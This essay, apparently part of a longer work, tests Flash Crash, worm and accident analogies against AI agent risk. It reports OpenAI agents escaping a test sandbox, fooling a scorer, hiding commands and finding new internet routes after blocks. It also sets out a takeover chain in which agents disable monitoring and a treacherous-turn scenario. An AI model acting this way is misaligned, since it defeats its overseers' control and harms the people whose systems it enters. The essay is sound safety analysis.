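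At 2:32 in the afternoon, with share prices already falling, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of US shares. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

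A simplified model shows how the feedback could get out of hand. Let V be the volume per minute that has nothing to do with the program, S the number of contracts the program sells in a minute, and *m* the number of times each of those contracts changes hands within that minute. In the next minute the program sells

0.09 × (V + mS)

If *m*, the number of times each contract changes hands, stays the same, sales settle at 0.09V / (1 − 0.09m). That is about 10% of V when *m* is 1 and 32% when *m* is 8. If *m* is above about 11 (1/0.09 ≈ 11.1), sales keep growing until the contracts run out. The program follows the same rule in every case, and only the other traders' behavior differs.

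This is grade 2 behavior, feedback on one variable. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value (CNNMoney, 2010). Most prices recovered within about twenty minutes.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom tells the story in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that greatly exceed human abilities. He concludes that simple programs can interact in unexpected ways, and that a program will keep following a sensible instruction after the assumption behind it has failed. The fund's instruction assumed that high volume meant plenty of willing buyers. Both conclusions hold for fixed programs. Bostrom also calls the story a digression, because the programs were not very intelligent and the threat they posed was fundamentally different from the one that worries him.

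This caveat can get lost when readers retell the story. Grossi (2016), in *Superintelligence*, tells readers to replace the Terminator with the Flash Crash as their metaphor for the dangers of AI. He mentions that the trading programs were not especially intelligent but leaves out Bostrom's point that the threat was of a different kind. He then describes an AI that runs a paperclip factory and gasses or imprisons its owners so they cannot switch it off. The trading program kept selling because it had no instruction to stop, while the imagined AI predicts what its owners will do and acts first, which is grade 5 behavior. The metaphor illustrates that harm needs no malice, but it is not evidence about whether an AI would resist its owners.

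The Flash Crash is not an ideal example even for that purpose. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* recounts that regulators accused a trader named Sarao of placing deceptive orders that contributed to the crash, so some malice may have been involved. The article argues that looking for a single culprit is a mistake, because modern markets are so complex and tightly connected that small events can have large effects. Knight Capital's loss also illustrates harm without malice, and it involved no suspected manipulator.

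In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark lists software failures from several industries, including the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket on its first flight in 1996 and the massive overdoses that the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave to patients. These systems had fixed behavior, and the list is good evidence that ordinary software mistakes can kill people and destroy expensive equipment. A longer list would strengthen that evidence, but it still would not show what a system does when someone tries to stop it.

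Tegmark's main conclusion is that people should prepare for powerful technology before accidents happen. People learned to manage fire and cars by making mistakes and then inventing fire extinguishers and seat belts, but he argues that mistakes become too harmful for this approach as technology grows more powerful. His argument depends on the size of the possible damage, so it would also apply to a very powerful fixed program.

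### Safety functions installed in advance

Bostrom also concludes from the Flash Crash that safety functions for advanced AI must be in place in advance and must work without waiting for a person. At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds, and when trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise. The exchange had installed the mechanism beforehand because people could not have reacted quickly enough.

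The program kept selling after the pause, though. It had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the rest around or after the pause, finishing at about 2:51, while prices were mostly rising. The pause helped because it gave other traders time to come back and buy.

Other safety functions did less well that afternoon. The market-wide circuit breakers, which were supposed to halt all share trading in a crash, never activated because prices did not fall far enough. Many trading firms' own automatic pauses did activate, and with so many firms withdrawing at once, some shares had almost no buyers or sellers left. Trades went through at prices as low as a penny and as high as $100,000, and the exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 of them. Safety functions can therefore fail to activate, or make things worse when many activate together.

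An adaptive seller would have been harder to pause, because the exchange had stopped trading in only one product. A system whose goal was to reduce its exposure to falling share prices could have sold a fund that tracks the same index instead. OpenAI's agents found a way around their sandbox, which was also a safety function installed in advance. Bostrom's lesson is sound, but for agents the safety measure has to cover every route, and the agent must not be able to edit or avoid it.

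In *Book Review*, a post from April 2026, Eden quotes Bostrom's lesson and asks where those safety functions are now. The question is fair, though Eden exaggerates in saying that the crash very nearly destabilized the financial world, since the major indices closed only about 3% down. Part of the answer is that some of the newer safety functions still depend on people to act. OpenAI's new monitoring alerts staff, who then have to pause the work themselves, whereas the Chicago exchange's pause was automatic.

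One of Bostrom's own proposals is closer to the exchange's mechanism. Grossi describes it as an "Ethernet port of Eden," a connection that appears to lead to the internet but shuts down an AI that tries to use it. Such a tripwire might have caught some of the July agents, which sought internet access. It would also have taken the decision away from the staff who let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. But an agent that suspected a trap could avoid it, and agents that shared a message board could warn one another after the first was shut down.

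In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use engineering cases to argue that preparation may not be enough. Engineers cannot repair most space probes after launch. A nuclear reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react, as at Chernobyl. In computer security, attackers search for flaws the designers missed. Yudkowsky and Soares think that building a superintelligent AI would combine these difficulties, and that a first serious failure would leave nobody alive to try again.

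Only the security case involves an adaptive opponent. The probe and reactor cases show that a design sometimes has to work the first time, which is also true of fixed systems. None of the cases shows that an AI would want to harm people or could defeat them. The book relies on separate arguments for those claims, chiefly that training gives AI systems goals nobody chose and that a superintelligent system would be able to pursue them despite human opposition. Chernobyl can't settle whether those arguments are right.

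People seem to get more than one try with today's reckless agents. The July attack was a serious containment failure, but OpenAI was able to shut down the agents and change its safeguards. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this, because their claim is about far more capable systems.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

One common argument is that nobody will be able to switch off a dangerous AI, because nobody managed to eradicate worms such as Conficker. This argument fails the second check. Conficker's author adapted the worm, though people who make this argument often say that malware itself adapts. The argument also depends on the AI having already spread to computers its owner does not control, as the worms had.

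A more careful warning is that a good safety record can mislead. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, Bostrom imagines a future in which automated cars and weapons have occasional accidents but become safer as they become smarter. People conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a much more capable system in a sandbox, see only good behavior, and let it out, with disastrous results. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well while it is weak and changes once it is strong enough to get its way.

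The story is invented, so it cannot show that this is likely. Its purpose is to show that a good record would not rule it out, and a short calculation shows when that is right. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is the treacherous kind, and that a safe system always passes its tests. If a treacherous system also always passes, then no number of passed tests changes the 10%. If it gives itself away in half of all tests, the chance that it is treacherous after five clean tests is

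(0.1 × 0.5^5) / (0.1 × 0.5^5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.35%

Bostrom's warning therefore depends on how well the system can hide, and hiding requires a model of the people testing it. The old worms had no such model. The agents of July 2026 tried to fool an automated scorer while writing openly about it in their reasoning, so they would probably have failed many tests. But AI systems that suspect they are being tested are a step toward the situation Bostrom describes.

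In another version of the treacherous turn, the AI doesn't need to hide anything. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers while that is its best method, then discovers that it could pursue the same goal by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. This version is more relevant to reckless agents because it requires only adaptive behavior and disregard for limits. In such cases, a good record is weak evidence about what an agent will do when it has new tools or abilities, even if it has never deceived anyone.

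A 2026 report uses the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" for future AI systems that could carry out complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. It opens with the Morris worm and predicts that the first encounter with such an agent would be far worse. The report passes the fourth check because it describes the worm as simple code and says that the agents would coordinate many copies of themselves, gather resources and evade shutdown.

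The report draws a lesson about preparation from the Morris worm, citing the founding of the Computer Emergency Response Team after the outbreak as a model for a similar investment now. It also cites the worm and NotPetya as attacks that spread more widely than their makers expected, and says that autonomy would compound the problem. Losing control of an agent would be a different problem, because the agent would work against its operators' attempts to stop it, which neither worm did.

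The report supports its forecast mainly with evidence about AI. It cites estimates that the length of the software tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, and the length of cyber tasks every eight. Extending these trends gives an arrival date for such agents of 2028 to 2030, which the report calls naive. Small differences in the rate matter, because over three years task length grows about 23-fold (2^4.5) if it doubles every eight months and about 35-fold (2^5.14) if it doubles every seven. The report also considers loss of control unlikely with early versions and more speculative than deliberate misuse, which a reader who remembers only the opening comparison would miss.

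Ajeya Cotra, one of the three independent investigators of the July attack, starts from a case in which the systems did adapt. In a personal commentary that August, she compared the attack with the publicly known misbehavior of six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or looked up answers. She wrote that, by comparison, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. The figure is her judgment of how far the attack went toward a takeover, but a reader could easily mistake it for the probability of one.

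Cotra expects that by about the end of February 2027, the leading agents will probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company. She considers it plausible that a takeover would follow in stages. The agents would disable the monitoring meant to detect them, recruit later, more capable models, and gain control of the company as it handed more of its work to AI. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the same systems.

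The chain has five steps, counting the hidden operation itself. If each step has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a 59% chance (0.9^5). If each has a 50% chance, the whole chain has a 3% chance. The July attack is good evidence about some of the early steps, because agents shared access, hid commands and left tools that later agents used. It is much weaker evidence about whether agents could control a company, and almost no evidence about armies.

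The forecast also requires agents' goals to change. Cotra acknowledges that the July agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to plan for the long term, but thinks they easily could have if they had been focused on fooling human investigators. Many of them gave up their own runs to help the group, which could be the beginning of a lasting common purpose or just another way to get through a test. Her estimate of how fast things are changing is also uncertain. She compares the July attack with what the public knew six months earlier, but OpenAI later found that agents had been leaving one another notes in May, so the change may have been more gradual than it looked from outside.

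Cotra warns that July may have been the last clear warning, because future agents could cover their tracks and companies could play down what they find. This is possible, but it makes the forecast hard to test, since new incidents would support it and a quiet year would not count against it. A thorough outside search of an AI company's computers could count against it if investigators found no unauthorized agents, accounts or stored messages, since that would be evidence that no hidden operation had started there.

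## Judging reassurances about AI that cite runaway automation

The same four checks apply to writers who cite runaway programs to calm fears about AI. Even if people have always brought such programs under control, the conclusion that they will control AI agents too needs as much support as a warning based on the same programs. Few of the writers below are complacent. Several want strict limits on agents, and they mainly dispute that agents are a new kind of danger.

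### AI as a normal technology

The best-known reassurance is probably *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but took decades. They argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

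Narayanan and Kapoor draw on several cases of automation. The Flash Crash led to new curbs on trading. Safety concerns stretched the testing and improvement of self-driving cars over two decades, and less careful companies fell behind Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise lost its license. In nuclear reactors, narrow automatic tools handle whatever is too fast for people, who still control the system as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that companies usually have good reasons to prevent accidents and that regulation can help where they don't. They also think people can control AI in many ways without approving its every action, such as monitoring it, installing automatic shutoffs and giving it only the access it needs.

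Much of this doesn't depend on whether AI adapts. Hospitals and companies adopt new technology slowly because of how people and institutions work, and that would be true of an adaptive system too. The argument about control does depend on it, because an agent may look for a way around a shutoff that would have stopped a trading program. Narayanan and Kapoor do consider an agent that escapes and copies itself. They class this as misalignment, meaning that the system acts against its developer's or user's intent, and call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. Their main proposed defense is to strengthen whatever the agent might attack.

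People who offer these reassurances also expect organizations to filter out dangerous systems early. In their view, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important.

The events at OpenAI were a rough test of this filter, and it worked badly. Staff saw forbidden internet access in May and received an alert in June, but let the testing continue. The filter partly worked, since the model behind most of the attack was for research only and OpenAI cut off access to it afterward. But the agents did their damage during a test, before anyone had given them an important job, so a filter that relies on early tests also requires those tests to be safe.

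Narayanan and Kapoor write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that a human attacker can cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI. The same is true of a reckless AI agent.

That essay responds to Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people dealt with computer worms without restricting access to computers or the internet. Companies paid outsiders to report vulnerabilities, improved browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically and got better at patching. For a brief period, though, attackers had the advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

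This history is better evidence than a count of contained worms would be, because the people who wrote the worms adapted. But they adapted at human speed, and it is less clear that patching can keep up with agents that look for new routes around the clock. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools have found vulnerabilities on a superhuman scale for years, and became a core part of defense even though anyone could download them. This is good reason to expect AI to help defenders find bugs. But those tools do not use the bugs they find to break into other companies, so their record is weak evidence about whether an agent that might do so can be contained.

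Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) returned to the subject after the July attack in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which offers "a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities." They call the attack the most prominent of several loss-of-control incidents, and mention OpenAI agents that communicated through an old wiki and others that attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code. Their 2025 essay had put the word "escapes" in quotation marks when it discussed an agent getting loose, but the new one starts from cases in which agents did get loose.

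### Accidents as lessons

The idea of a normal accident could support either alarm or reassurance. Charles Perrow developed it in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It applies to systems whose parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see, and in which one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. In such a system, small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one, even under flawless management. Perrow concluded that society should redesign some of these systems and abandon others.

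The July incident fits this description fairly well. Impossible tasks, persistent models and a shared package server were each manageable, and OpenAI did not foresee what they would do together. But dangerous combinations in a power plant arise by chance, not because its parts search for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one combination of events in 10,000 causes an accident. If one random combination occurs at the plant each day, the accident will happen after about 27 years on average. If 700 agents each try a different combination every hour, they will try all 10,000 in about 14 hours. Perrow's theory may therefore understate how often an adaptive system will have such accidents.

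Others deny that the accident was normal in Perrow's sense. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident." The disregarded alert in June suggests that the incident was preventable, though perhaps not "perfectly." A follower of Perrow could reply that almost any accident looks preventable afterward, and that if this one had been prevented, a different one might still have happened later.

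The Foundation for American Innovation essay accepts that such accidents will happen but rejects Perrow's conclusion. It argues that society can decide that accepting an accident is better than rebuilding a technology from scratch, and that failures produce knowledge and push people to prevent the next one. The essay claims that Perrow did not consider the first possibility. This is a little unfair, because he compared each technology's potential for catastrophe with what would be lost by doing without it, and would have abandoned only nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

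The essay's evidence is the response to the Morris worm, which its author acknowledges was slow. It took five weeks to officially announce the Computer Emergency Response Team, which began with four part-time workers, some with no security background. When the Melissa virus struck in 1999, much of the world still had no equivalent team. The international network took until about 2005 to build, and the author warns that there is no time to be that slow again. None of this evidence depends on how the worm behaved, so the case for building similar institutions for AI incidents is sound.

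The essay's claim that people should "even welcome" incidents like the July attack is weaker. An accident is worth welcoming only if what people learn from it prevents enough later harm. Suppose there will be twenty more incidents, each with a 1% chance of becoming a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 18%. If the lessons of the first accident halve the risk in each later incident, the total falls to 9.5%. If they only close one of twenty equally dangerous routes, each risk falls to 0.95% and the total to 17.4%. Halving the risk is more likely with a fixed program, since a patch stops every copy that relies on the patched hole. With agents, it would require a lesson that applies to many routes, such as better monitoring.

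The Foundation for American Innovation essay also calls the agents' messages "a modern-day version of Morris's code" and recommends analyzing them the same way. The messages deserve study, but they only record what one group of agents did in July, whereas Morris's code specified everything his worm could do.

### Prompt loops that lose their way

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* (2026), the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport argues that talk of AI going rogue obscures something more mundane. He describes an agent as just a fairly simple program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step. Chaining together thousands of these requests is, in his words, "an extended game of actuated telephone," and will almost certainly garble the original goal. Newport therefore blames the companies that run these loops. He wants them to stop such experiments and wants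 regulators to hold them strictly accountable for any damage.

His conclusion about blame does not depend on whether the software adapts, since a company whose fixed program kept breaking into other people's servers would be just as responsible. His conclusion is also compatible with the view that agents are hard to control. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) points out that AI companies can be responsible for what their models do without fully controlling them.

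The claim that the goal gets garbled matters more for predicting what agents will do. If it were true, long-running agents should end up pursuing many different goals. If each step had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the original goal, only about 14% of agents would still have it after 2,000 steps (0.999^2000 ≈ 0.14). Yet when Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the motives of 100 attacking agents, it classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it. A reader commenting on Newport's article objected that the agents had devised a few technical goals and pursued them "intelligently and persistently."

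Similar evidence comes from people who are unlikely to exaggerate what AI can do. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticized Google's report that a team of its agents had built an operating system for about $900. Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs. The critics still counted the experiment as part of mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck or confused.

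Newport could correctly reply that the July agents had lost the goal that mattered, since OpenAI wanted to know whether they could exploit a weakness and the agents were trying to get a passing score. But an agent whose goal keeps changing will probably abandon a blocked route and do something else, while one that holds steadily to the wrong goal will keep looking for another way to reach it, as several of these agents did. The message board may have helped keep them focused on that goal, so a single agent working alone might drift more.

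Newport's warning against trusting what the agents wrote is better supported. Studies have found that a model's written reasoning can differ from how it reached its answer, and he suspects that some of the more dramatic passages echo science fiction in the training data. This weakens any classification of the agents' motives, including the figure of 97 in 100. It does not affect the blocking test, which depends only on the agents' actions. They reached the internet by a new route after OpenAI had closed the old one.

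A simple loop that calls a model can pass that test. The loop's code may be as rigid as Code Red's, but when one approach is blocked, the model can suggest another that nobody listed in advance. Describing only the loop therefore leaves out the part that adapts.

Newport also corrected his account of how the agents worked together. He had first explained a "swarm" as a way of keeping prompts short, in which one main loop hands out steps to smaller loops. On 1 September he added that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent loops at the same time, with little or no delegation. This affects how people would stop such a group, because ending a main loop would presumably end the smaller loops that depend on it, but ending one independent loop leaves the rest running.

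### Damage from mediocre programs

An older argument holds that the immediate danger comes from unintelligent software. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, warned that "mediocre computer programs can cause significant damage if left unchecked." OODA Loop quotes the passage without naming him, but Nelson (2014), in *Maybe it is time to fear the robots*, attributes the same point, with the same example of a stock-market flash crash, to an article by Marcus in the Wall Street Journal. Marcus (2014), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t a Threat–Yet*, thought that superintelligent machines were unlikely to arrive soon, but that people were already handing a great deal of control to automated systems.

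Marcus wrote that minor bugs had caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars in minutes during flash crashes. His description fits Knight Capital's loss better than the 2010 crash, in which the fund's selling program followed its instructions. An essay published by Edge cites Knight and warns that "mindless machines" can wreak havoc because they cannot question their own actions. Popular Science's *The Looming Threat of Artificial Unintelligence* cites the 2010 crash and expects most AI failures to be comparatively boring ones that waste money or break bones.

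These writers are right that a program can do great damage without intelligence. Their argument is a bad reassurance only if a reader concludes that intelligence would add nothing to the danger. Marcus did not conclude this: he called mediocre programs the clear and present danger, "if not the greatest long-term danger," and Nelson quotes his worry that nobody could predict or regulate what would come next.

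The choice between mediocre and superintelligent programs also leaves out the agents of 2026. They spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist, which is not a sign of superintelligence, but they also found a previously unknown weakness. A risk estimate for such agents cannot be based on either category.

Adaptation also changes which remedies work. Marcus suggested more research on program verification, which means proving that a program does what its specification requires. Verification suits a trading program whose permitted behavior someone can write down. It is much harder for an agent, although engineers could still verify parts of the sandbox around it.

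Marcus's colleague Ernest Davis proposed a remedy that makes good use of the difference between fixed and adaptive systems. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a critical review of Bostrom's book, Davis (2014) recommends that conventional, well-understood programs run power grids and nuclear weapons. People would have to protect these programs from sabotage by AI, but they already have to protect them from human saboteurs. The comparison is fair because human saboteurs also adapt, though it may understate how fast and numerous AI attackers could be.

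Davis is less convincing on shutdown. He thinks it would be very easy to build an off switch that a machine cannot block, by hiding a device inside it that cuts the power on a signal. He may be right, and OpenAI's shutdown did work, but the harder part was learning that the agents needed to be shut down. An off switch is of little use if an agent can disable the monitoring that tells people when to use it. Platformer cites a Reuters report in which one person said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests of OpenAI's models.

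### Arguments against analogy

One response to all these comparisons is to stop making them. In *Against Most, but Not All, AI Risk Analogies* (2024), Matthew Barnett argues that people often mistake analogies for arguments, and that an analogy can make it seem that we have a credible model of AI when we don't. He criticizes comparing AI to arriving aliens because people build AI systems and shape them to fill roles in human society. He accepts that an analogy can help explain an idea to someone new to it. He mainly criticizes warnings, but his objection applies equally to a reassuring comparison with electricity.

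Matthijs Maas's 2023 review collected 55 metaphors for AI and examined how they can affect policy. A metaphor can make one kind of law seem natural before anyone has argued for it. For example, calling AI a tool can make it seem obvious to regulate the people who use it, while comparing it to an escaped worm can do the same for quarantine.

But it is hard to think about a new technology without comparing it to anything. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI risk has no useful reference class, so probability estimates are only personal judgments. They also assume that AI will follow well-established patterns from past technologies unless specific evidence shows otherwise. The two positions are compatible, since a pattern can guide expectations without yielding a number. Their assumption is reasonable for the speed of adoption, but the July attack is some of the specific evidence against applying past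 patterns to the control of AI.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to the same step from another direction. Even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it does not follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair, although its author thinks that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct anyway.

A comparison is more useful if the writer names the feature it relies on. "Agents are like worms" is too vague to check, but a blocking test can disprove the claim that "agents, like worms, will fail once we patch the hole they use."

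Without that step, a reassuring record and a frightening story are equally weak. Evidence should change an estimate only if it is more likely on one view than on another. For the view that agents are hard to contain, the rule is

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if agents are hard to contain / chance of the evidence if they are easy to contain)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that agents are hard to contain, and then learns that people contained hundreds of fixed programs. If those programs succeeded or failed for reasons unrelated to agents, this record is equally likely whether or not agents are hard to contain, so the estimate stays at 20%. A vivid account of Knight Capital's 45 minutes of runaway trading would not change it either.

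The old cases carry some information if agents would face the same defenders. Say the good record had a 90% chance if agents are easy to contain and a 60% chance if they are hard. The estimate then falls to 14%:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14

A bad episode with the two chances reversed would raise the estimate to 27%. Evidence from agents could change it much more. If an agent would get past a block 90% of the time on the first view and 10% on the second, a single escape would raise the estimate from 20% to 69%, and a single failure would lower it to under 3%.
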